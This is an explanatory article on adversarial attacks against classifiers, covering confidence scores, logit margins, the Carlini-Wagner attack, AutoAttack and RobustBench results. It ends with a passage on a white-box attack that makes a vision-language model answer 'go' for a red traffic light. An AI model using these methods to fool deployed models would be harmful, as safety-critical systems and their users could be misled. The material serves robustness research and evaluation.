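# Untargeted and targeted adversarial attacks on classifiers, and how confidence scores guide the search

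## What confidence scores are, and the two goals an attacker can have

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to an input, usually a small one, that makes the classifier give a wrong label. A classifier is any program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or program files into malicious and benign. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images. An attacker can alter the colour values of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the label changes. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing such inputs in image classification.

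Researchers study adversarial attacks partly for security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions malicious files that pass as benign and advertisements that an ad-blocker takes for ordinary content. The paper also gives a reason that applies even when nobody is attacking the system. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests will almost always show no failures, but a deliberate search can find them.

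An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any label other than the true one, while a targeted attack succeeds only when it gives a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Many classifiers return scores along with the label, and these help greatly with either goal. A small change to a photograph of a cat may move the scores even if the label stays "cat", so the attacker can tell whether the change helped long before the label flips. The attacker judges this by the objective, a single number that they compute from the scores and try to raise or lower.

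### From logits to a confidence vector

A neural network that distinguishes K classes first computes K raw scores, z_1 to z_K, known as logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The list of all the p_i is the confidence vector. Every class shares the same divisor and the exponential function is increasing, so the p_i rank the classes in the same order as the logits. The classifier's label is the class with the largest p_i. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores cat 0.60, dog 0.25, fox 0.10 and truck 0.05. The label is "cat", and "dog" is the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score.

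Researchers call a classifier calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are correct. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so a score of 0.60 for "cat" may not mean a 60% chance that the picture shows a cat. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of their day were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy, while the two nearly matched for a much older five-layer design.

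Confidence can also be too low. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared older and newer image models on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and found that the newer ones were underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2% of the images correctly and had an expected calibration error of 0.094, meaning that its confidence and accuracy differed by about nine percentage points on average. The older Vision Transformer labelled fewer images correctly (81.8%), but its calibration error was only 0.038.

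The usual fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which multiplies every logit by the same positive number before the softmax step. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this keeps the classes in the same order and so changes no label. Doubling the logits of the cat photograph raises "cat" from 0.60 to about 0.83. Two classifiers can therefore agree on the label of every possible image but report quite different confidence. An attacker can still use poorly calibrated scores, because the search needs only scores that change when the input changes slightly and are reported with enough digits to show the difference.

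### How large a change may be

Here x is the original input, y is its true class, and C(x) is the label the classifier gives it. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if its label is wrong and its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation bound. Without a bound the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The bound rests on the assumption, stated by Carlini and colleagues, that a small enough change does not alter what the input really is, so y is still the right answer for x′.

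Carlini and Wagner describe three ways to measure the distance, all of them in wide use:

- The L0 norm counts how many pixels changed, however much each one changed.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. It puts no limit on how many values change.

A change can be small under one norm and large under another. In a 32 by 32 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, shifting every colour value by 8/255 is a change of about 0.03 in the L-infinity norm, about 1.74 in the L2 norm, and 1,024 in the L0 norm, which is every pixel. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white is a change of exactly 1 in all three. Success rates under different norms are therefore not comparable, even when the bounds are similar numbers.

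None of the three norms measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede, and real attackers often face other constraints. A malware writer, for example, can change as much of the file as they like as long as the program still works. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting highly limited but defend it, arguing that a classifier that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. However, success in the norm-bounded setting doesn't show that a classifier will hold up under those conditions.

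Some researchers look for the smallest change that achieves the attacker's goal. Others fix the bound ε in advance and look for any change within it that succeeds, using as few queries as possible. A query is one input sent to the model and one answer received. *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) describes this second approach as the common one when the attacker cannot see inside the model.

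### The two goals, and how they are related

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) puts each goal in a single condition. With t for the target class, which must differ from y:

untargeted: C(x′) ≠ y

targeted: C(x′) = t

Papers define the success of an untargeted attack differently. Lord and colleagues require the new label to differ from the classifier's original prediction, whereas *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), requires it to differ from the true label. The two definitions are equivalent when the classifier labels the original input correctly, and most experiments start only from such inputs. Otherwise, an attack can succeed under the true-label definition without changing the input, as it would on one input in five for a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

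With only two classes the goals are the same, since there is just one wrong label to reach. With more, a simple relation holds between them. A classifier gives exactly one label to each input. If the label of x′ is not y, it must be some particular wrong class t, and then x′ is also a success for the targeted attack on t. Conversely, any success for a targeted attack is a success for the untargeted one. The inputs that satisfy the untargeted goal are thus the union, over all wrong classes, of the inputs that satisfy each targeted goal, and an untargeted attack can succeed within ε exactly when a targeted attack on at least one wrong class can. For the smallest possible changes, this gives:

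smallest untargeted change = minimum over all t ≠ y of the smallest change that reaches t

If the cat photograph needs a change of size 0.5 to become "dog", 0.9 to become "fox" and 1.6 to become "truck", the smallest untargeted change is 0.5. A targeted attack needs no larger change if the target is "dog", but needs one more than three times as large if the target is "truck". Because results for targeted attacks depend heavily on how the target is chosen, Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest wrong class and the hardest wrong class.

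The relation concerns which adversarial inputs exist within the bound, and a search can fail to find them. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a very small example. The input is a single number, and there are three classes, with class 0 the true one. Moving the input to the right brings class 1's score closer to class 0's, but never past it within the bound. Moving to the left brings class 2's score closer, and near the left edge it overtakes class 0's. An untargeted search that always closes the gap to the nearest rival goes right if it starts in the right half, and ends at the right edge, where the input is still classified correctly. It succeeds half the time from one random starting point, and 75% of the time with two independent starts. Two targeted searches, one for each wrong class, succeed every time, because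 class 1's score doesn't affect the search for class 2.

Gowal and colleagues drew a million random linear classifiers of this kind. With two starts, the untargeted search found 96.16% of the adversarial examples that existed, and 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was within reach. Running one targeted search per wrong class found all of them, and the paper proves that this always works for linear classifiers if the permitted changes form a convex set. The proof does not extend to deep networks, and the paper constructs cases in which the ordinary untargeted search does better. Still, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) found the same advantage for targeted searches in nearly all its comparisons on larger image sets. An untargeted attack is never harder in principle, but Carlini and Wagner describe it as a faster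 and often less accurate substitute for attacking every target and keeping the closest result. On ImageNet, attacking every target takes 999 searches per image.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker searches depends on what the classifier reveals. The possibilities, from most to least, are these:

- The whole model, with its structure and all its parameters. The attacker can calculate the gradient, that is, how fast the objective changes with each input value, without guesswork. Papers call this white-box access and everything below it black-box.
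- All the scores. The attacker sends inputs and receives the complete confidence vector, but nothing from inside the model.
- A few scores. The service returns only the highest-ranking classes, which Suya and colleagues consider the usual case for commercial services, Google's Cloud Vision among them.
- Labels only. A face-recognition system may answer "match" or "no match" and leave it at that.
- Nothing. Someone who writes malware may have no way to test it on the victim's filter. Such an attacker can still work on a surrogate model, one that he owns, and hope that the result carries over.

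An attacker who sees only the scores, not the whole model, has to estimate the gradient by querying the model. One way is to nudge one input value at a time and watch how the scores change, but the number of queries then grows in proportion to the size of the input, as Lord and colleagues note. The image network Inception-v3 takes 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values, so a single estimate would use more than a quarter of a million queries. The search is even harder for an attacker who sees only labels, because almost every nudge leaves the label unchanged and the attacker learns nothing from it.

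### The basic objectives

The most obvious objective is to lower p_y, the probability of the true class, in an untargeted attack, or to raise p_t, the probability of the target class, in a targeted one. Many attacks instead use the cross-entropy, which training normally minimises. The cross-entropy for a class is minus the logarithm of its probability, so an untargeted attacker raises −log p_y and a targeted attacker lowers −log p_t.

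Cross-entropy, −log p_t, ranks any two candidate changes the same way as the target's probability, p_t, because the logarithm always rises with its argument. An attack that only compares candidates and keeps the better one therefore gains nothing from using cross-entropy instead. An attack that follows the gradient does benefit, because the gradient of cross-entropy stays large when the target is unlikely. When p_t is 0.001, for example, a small increase in the target's logit raises p_t at a rate of only about 0.001 per unit but lowers −log p_t at a rate of about 0.999.

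The margin works differently. It compares the true class with its strongest rival:

untargeted margin = z_y − (largest z_j among all j ≠ y)

targeted margin = (largest z_j among all j ≠ t) − z_t

Each attack lowers its own margin and succeeds once that margin is below zero. Some targeted searches, including the one Gowal and colleagues use, track only the difference between the true class's score and the target's. Pushing this difference below zero guarantees a wrong label, but not the target label, because a third class may score higher than both.

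These margins use logits, which a score-based attacker never receives. The confidence vector is enough to compute them. Write S for the sum in the divisor of the softmax formula. Then log p_i = z_i − log S for every class, with the same S throughout, and subtraction removes it:

log p_i − log p_j = (z_i − log S) − (z_j − log S) = z_i − z_j

The attacker can't recover the logits from the probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The attacker can still recover a margin, because it is a difference between logits and the constant cancels. If the operator has applied temperature scaling, the result is the original margin times a fixed positive number, so its sign and the order of two candidates stay the same. If the service returns only some of the scores, the attacker can calculate margins only for those classes. The calculation also fails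 for a score rounded to zero, because zero has no logarithm.

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_y) shows where probability and margin part ways:

p_y = 1 / (1 + sum over all j ≠ y of exp(z_j − z_y))

The softmax sum includes every class's score, so p_y, the probability of the true class, falls when any other class's score rises relative to the true class's. The untargeted margin compares the true class only with the highest-scoring other class.

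### A worked example with four classes

Suppose the attacker has tried two small changes, A and B, to the cat photograph. He can keep one of them and build on it.

| | Original | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat (true class) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| fox | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| truck | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| cat minus runner-up, in probabilities | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
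| cat minus runner-up, in logits | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| cat minus truck, in logits | 2.48 | 1.24 | 2.77 |

An attacker who tries to lower the probability of "cat" keeps A, which reduces it to 0.45, compared with 0.48 for B. An attacker who tries to lower the untargeted margin keeps B, which has a margin of 0.04, compared with 0.17 for A. Computing the margin from logits leads to the same choice.

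The disagreement comes from where the lost probability went. Change A lowered "cat" by 0.15 and spread that probability over all three rivals. More than half went to "truck", the class furthest behind, and only 0.03 went to "dog". Change B lowered "cat" by less, 0.12, but it also took a total of 0.07 from "fox" and "truck" and moved the whole 0.19 to "dog", leaving it just below "cat". The label flips only when a single rival scores higher than "cat", whatever the rivals' combined score. With four classes, "cat" always keeps the label above 0.50 and always loses it below 0.25. Between those values, the label also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the rivals. With 1,000 classes, that range extends from 0.50 down to 0.001.

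An attacker targeting "truck" would choose change A under every objective. It raises the probability of "truck" from 0.05 to 0.13 and halves the logit gap between "cat" and "truck". Change B, the better step for an untargeted attacker, moves the image further from "truck" than the original photograph was, increasing the logit gap from 2.48 to 2.77. The difference between the "cat" and "truck" probabilities hides this setback, since it falls from 0.55 to 0.45 under B because "cat" loses probability to "dog". An attacker targeting "dog" would choose B.

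The first step does not determine the outcome of the whole search. Following the margin commits the attacker to "dog", and if the score for "dog" can approach the score for "cat" but never exceed it within the bound, the attacker gets stuck, as in Gowal and colleagues' three-class case. Change A might then have been the better start.

The preference for A among attackers who lower the "cat" score also depends on the scale of the logits. If the operator doubles all the logits, no label changes, but "cat" now scores about 0.64 after A and 0.54 after B, so the same attacker keeps B. Doubling the logits widens the lead of the stronger classes, so the weak rivals that made A look good count for less. The logit margins double to 0.95 and 0.17 and still favour B.

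## Full access to the model: the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack

With the whole model in hand, an attacker can compute a gradient for about the cost of running the network once forwards and once backwards. The earliest attacks on neural networks worked this way. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed a targeted problem. Given an image x and a target class t, they looked for the smallest change r, in the L2 norm, that makes the classifier answer t while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum instead:

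c · |r| + loss(x + r, t)

The loss is small when the network favours t, and the constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. With this method they made AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, label varied photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them kept their correct label, whereas computed changes of about 0.06 left none correctly labelled.

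Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single untargeted step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of −log p_y)

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, in whichever direction lowers the probability of the true class. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that this works because networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though each input moves by only ε. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one step gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A stronger network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

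Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step many times with a small step size α, and after each step cut the pixel values back to within ε of the original. The two goals then differ only in the class and the sign:

untargeted: x′ + α · sign(gradient of −log p_y)

targeted: x′ − α · sign(gradient of −log p_t)

They added the targeted version because untargeted errors on ImageNet are often dull, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They set t to the class with the lowest score on the original image, which is usually very unlike the true class, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. However, they measured how often the network stopped predicting the correct label, which can happen without the network predicting the target.

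### From a label to a number that can fall

Carlini and Wagner returned to the problem of the smallest targeted change. The condition C(x′) = t is awkward for a gradient method, because almost every tiny step leaves the label as it was. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for an objective f, computed from the scores, that is zero or less exactly when the label is t. They then minimised

size of δ + c · f(x + δ)

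where δ is the change to the image. If c is too small, the search keeps δ small and never reaches the target. If c is too large, the search heads for the target by the steepest route and ends further from the original than it needed to. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that works, in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. To keep the pixel values legal they wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and let the search vary w.

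They compared seven candidates for f. The table gives the average L2 change on 1,000 MNIST trials, with the success rate in brackets. The "cut off" objectives stop at zero once the attack has succeeded, and the "smoothed" ones replace the sharp corner at that point with a curve.

| Objective to lower | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy for t | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
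| f2: margin in probabilities, cut off | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3: margin in probabilities, smoothed | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4: 0.5 − p_t, cut off | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5: a logarithm of p_t | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f6: margin in logits, cut off | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7: margin in logits, smoothed | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

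The most informative comparison is between f2, which uses probabilities, and f6, which uses logits. Both subtract the target's score from its strongest rival's, and both have the same criterion for success. The attack reached a random target in every trial with f6, but in only 44% of trials with f2. For the hardest target, f2's average change of 2.93 is misleadingly small because it covers only the 18% of trials that succeeded.

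Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the shape of the softmax. Along a straight line from the original image to an adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost evenly, but its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary between the classes. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A search on probabilities therefore needs a very large constant c to start moving (about a million, on average, for f4), but that value is far too large once the search has left the flat part. A margin in logits changes at a fairly steady rate, so one value of c can work for the whole search.

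Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, f1, but it is less convincing there because the gradient of cross-entropy stays large for an unlikely target unless rounding removes it. The printed formulas for f1 and f5 also seem to contain mistakes. The sign of f1 is wrong for minimising, and f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. This makes the gap between the f1 and f5 rows hard to interpret, but doesn't affect the gap between f2 and f6.

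For their final attack they chose f6 with one addition, a confidence parameter κ:

f(x′) = max( (largest z_j among all j ≠ t) − z_t , −κ )

This is the targeted margin with a floor at −κ. When κ is 0, f stops falling once the target's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. After that, the search only has to reduce the size of the change, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives as the benefit of this objective. The result lies almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until the target's logit leads by κ, which makes its probability exp(κ) times the runner-up's, or about 148 times when κ = 5. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main results and higher values for examples that also had to fool a second network.

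The other two norms required different methods. The L-infinity norm penalises only the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks one pixel's change while another grows, then does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes were below it. For the L0 norm, they ran the L2 attack, froze the pixel whose change had helped least, and repeated this until the attack failed.

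### The easiest, a random and the hardest target

The complete attack reached its target in every trial. The average changes were:

| | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, L0 (pixels) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

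CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The MNIST distances are well below those in the comparison of objectives. The two groups of figures would roughly agree if that comparison had recorded squared distances, so only figures within one table are safe to compare.

The extra change a targeted attack needs depends on the norm. On ImageNet, the hardest target needed 2.5 times the L-infinity change of the easiest one, seven times the L2 change, and more than a hundred times as many changed pixels. Even 5,200 pixels are only about 6% of the image. The true spread is probably wider, since Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 target classes per image rather than all 999. The easiest-target figure for CIFAR-10 is somewhat too low because it includes the fifth of the images that the network already misclassified. The average over the rest would be nearer 0.21.

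Carlini and Wagner also tested the older methods on ImageNet, using the step size that worked best for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack always reached the easiest target class, but it reached a random target in 2% of cases and never reached the hardest. The repeated version reached random targets in 99% of cases and the hardest in 98%. A single step is often enough to cause an error, but an attacker who wants a particular error has to adjust the direction over several steps.

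### When the softmax loses its gradient

Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence proposed by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. The defender trains a first network with a softmax that divides all logits by a temperature T, for instance 100, then trains a second network of the same shape, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first network's probabilities. The defender then uses the second network at a temperature of 1. Because that network learned to produce logits that would be divided by 100, they are about 100 times too large without the division. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the absolute values of a distilled network's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for a network trained without distillation.

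The effect on an untargeted search follows from the gradient of cross-entropy:

gradient of −log p_y = −(1 − p_y) · (gradient of z_y) + sum over all i ≠ y of p_i · (gradient of z_i)

When p_y is close to 1, the factor 1 − p_y and all the other p_i are close to 0, so the whole gradient is close to 0 too. Multiplying the logits of the cat photograph by 100 leaves "dog" with a probability of about 10^−38, near the smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold. The probabilities of "fox" and "truck" round to exactly 0, and that of "cat" rounds to 1. The same perturbations still change the label, but the attacker can no longer use the gradient to find them.

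A targeted search keeps its gradient in theory, but it also fails if the attacker's program rounds p_t to 0 before taking the logarithm. The attacker can avoid both failures by working with logits.

Papernot and colleagues had reported that distillation cut the success rate of attacks on MNIST from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 0.5% at a temperature of 100. With the logit objective, Carlini and Wagner succeeded every time against distilled networks. Distillation raised the average L2 change needed to reach a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, where the change was still very small.

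Switching to logits is not always enough. An earlier attack by Papernot's group chose pixels one pair at a time, by how much they raised the target's logit and lowered the sum of all the others. It failed on distilled networks even with logits, because it gave the least likely class the same weight as the leading rival. If a change raised the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, the attack rejected it, even though that class had no chance of becoming the prediction. The margin avoids this problem because it includes only the strongest rival. Undoing the scaling does not always help either. Dividing the logits by 100 made the method of Szegedy and colleagues work again, but the single gradient step still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

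### AutoAttack and a loss that ignores scale

Distillation had looked safe because its first testers used attacks that were too weak. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* to make such mistakes less likely. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without adjusting settings. It measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example within the bound. The attack may miss some adversarial examples, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one, and a lower figure means a better attack.

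The core of AutoAttack is an improved form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and moves the image back inside the bound whenever a step takes it outside. Ordinary PGD keeps the step size fixed. Croce and Hein's version starts with a step size of 2ε and checks progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the objective, or the best value has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

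They also changed the objective. Cross-entropy loses its gradient when the logits are large, and the logit margin is still sensitive to scale, so an extreme rescaling could in principle upset it as well. Their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by another gap between logits:

DLR = −(z_y − largest z_j among all j ≠ y) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) is the largest logit and z_(3) the third largest. The attacker tries to raise this number, which lies between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and becomes positive once it is wrong. If someone multiplies every logit by a positive number a, the numerator and the denominator both grow by the factor a, which cancels:

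−(a·z_y − a·largest z_j) / (a·z_(1) − a·z_(3)) = DLR

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss or its gradient at any input either, because both parts of the loss are differences between logits.

For the cat photograph, the DLR is −0.88/1.79, or −0.49. Change A, which spread the lost probability over all three rivals, raises it to −0.41. Change B, which moved it to "dog", raises it to −0.04. Doubling all the logits does not change these three values, whereas it reversed the choice of an attacker who only lowered the "cat" score. The denominator adds to B's advantage because it grows as the logit of "fox", the third class, falls further below the highest logit.

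For a targeted search the numerator becomes the gap between the true class and t, and the denominator changes too:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The old denominator would fail if the target were the class in third place. With "fox" as the target, the gap to "cat" would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio would stay at −1 however close "fox" came to "cat", as long as it remained third. Including the fourth class in the denominator removes the problem.

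Croce and Hein tried three objectives on 43 networks whose developers had trained them to resist L-infinity attacks. The average robust accuracies, with the best fixed-step version of PGD and with their own step rule, were:

| Objective | Fixed step | Adaptive step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the objective made a difference of four to five points, and changing the step rule made a difference of one to two. The DLR is only slightly better than the margin on average, and its main advantage is that it rarely fails badly. On individual networks, the margin was up to 21 points worse than the DLR and never more than 5 points better. The three objectives hardly differed on networks trained against L2 attacks.

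No objective is best against every defence. Against defences that add randomness, Croce and Hein got their best results with plain untargeted cross-entropy. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin was the most reliable single objective on average, though cross-entropy sometimes beat it. Switching between cross-entropy and one of the logit-based objectives within a run lowered measured accuracy by a further 1.05 to 1.39 points on average.

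### Nine targets in place of one untargeted run

AutoAttack measures untargeted robustness, but two of its four attacks are targeted. One uses the targeted DLR loss against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. The other, FAB, looks for the smallest change that reaches each of those classes. The remaining two are Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, and an untargeted attack that uses cross-entropy loss. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

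An untargeted search can fail because it pursues the closest rival class when a different class is within reach, as in the three-class example from Gowal and colleagues. Their multi-targeted attack is ordinary PGD, except that each restart takes a new target t and raises z_t − z_y. They explain that the problem matters most for good classifiers, because the fewer wrong classes are within reach, the more likely a random start is to lead towards one that isn't. Their theory covers networks that are linear near the image, and networks trained on adversarial examples tend to be nearly so. On one CIFAR-10 network, a single start per target did better than hundreds of restarts of ordinary PGD.

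With 180,000 gradient steps per image for each method, the multi-targeted attack was slightly but consistently stronger than ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. A network by Aleksander Madry and colleagues kept 44.51% robust accuracy under ordinary PGD and 44.05% under the multi-targeted attack. A network trained with a method called TRADES kept 53.70% and 53.07%. On MNIST, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, leaving 88.21% robust accuracy compared with 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST network being far from linear near its training images, so that many starting points help more than many targets. On ImageNet, a network with extra "denoising" layers looked more robust than the plain version under ordinary PGD, but the two were level under the multi-targeted attack.

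Croce and Hein found larger gains from targeting with the DLR loss. On an ImageNet network, robust accuracy fell from 32.0% with the untargeted version to 27.7% with nine targets. On one CIFAR-10 network, it fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. The targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons outside MNIST, but weaker in most comparisons on MNIST. The comparison is slightly uneven because the untargeted attack had five starts and the targeted one had nine, but Gowal and colleagues saw the same pattern with equal budgets.

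The nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet, where the attack could miss a class that starts low in the ranking and rises quickly. The limit saves a great deal of time, and a few targets may be enough. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, targeting only the two highest-ranked classes beat ordinary PGD on three of four CIFAR-10 networks. AutoAttack also uses fairly little computation overall. Its gradient-based parts make 19 runs of 100 iterations, about a hundredth as many iterations as Gowal and colleagues used, and its result for the TRADES network was 53.08%, almost exactly their figure.

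### What the better test changed

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks with deterministic defences. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the developers had reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. In the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the developers had used an attack that needed much more computation.

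| Network (CIFAR-10 unless stated) | Reported | Cross-entropy part alone | Targeted DLR part alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.22% |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues, 2019 (MNIST) | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

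The cross-entropy column shows how much a tester can overestimate robustness when the gradient vanishes. A tester using only cross-entropy would have found the network by Pang and colleagues robust on 89.48% of the images, although AutoAttack could break every one. Croce and Hein confirmed the cause on the network by Atzmon and colleagues, where nearly all entries of the cross-entropy gradient were zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective. The targeted DLR part was always less than 12 points worse than the best of the four parts, while the cross-entropy part was up to 89 points worse.

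### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, adopted AutoAttack as its common test. Its main CIFAR-10 table uses an L-infinity bound of 8/255 and labels the goal "untargeted". *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the leaderboard's current standard tool, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says that researchers regard AutoAttack as the most reliable evaluation to date.

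Some researchers shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB, on the grounds that it is much less effective than the other attacks, and uses only a quarter of the test images. This shortened test gives accuracies about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's, so small differences between papers may come from the test rather than the defence.

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and labelled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. The network dates from 2024, and its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, under the same bound, reached 59.53%. An attacker can still make the top network mislabel about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the leading RobustBench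 entry reached only 42.67% under AutoAttack and 75.22% on unaltered images.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, as it did for the second-placed entries. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse takes the leading network and adds an operation that removes small variations from its internal signals. AutoAttack then measured 75.28%, an apparent gain of more than 1.5 points. An attack adapted to the added operation lowered the figure to 73.10%, below that of the original network. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where the figure fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

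RobustBench ranks entries by the lowest accuracy anyone has found, and invites outside researchers to submit attacks tailored to a particular defence. It excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each input, because such features often hinder gradient attacks without making the classifier much more robust. Its figures therefore don't apply to defences of those kinds. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

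### "Stop" and "go" as classes

The same objectives work on models that generate text. In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrated this on PaliGemma 2, an openly available model that takes an image and text as input. The image showed a red traffic light, and the question, which the attacker could not change, was "should I stop or go?" Given the unmodified image, the model answered "stop".

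A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a logit for every token it knows. In this setup the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so it works as a classifier with as many classes as there are tokens. The attacker in the demonstration had the complete model, knew the question, and used PGD to lower

loss = z_stop − z_go

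This is the same difference that Gowal and colleagues use, with "stop" as the true class and "go" as the target. NVIDIA's log of the search reads as follows:

| Step | Logit of "stop" | Logit of "go" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.125 | 11.812 | 1.3125 |
| 8 | 9.062 | 13.250 | −4.1875 |
| 12 | 6.969 | 13.562 | −6.5938 |
| 16 | 5.938 | 13.750 | −7.8125 |
| 20 | 5.562 | 13.688 | −8.1250 |

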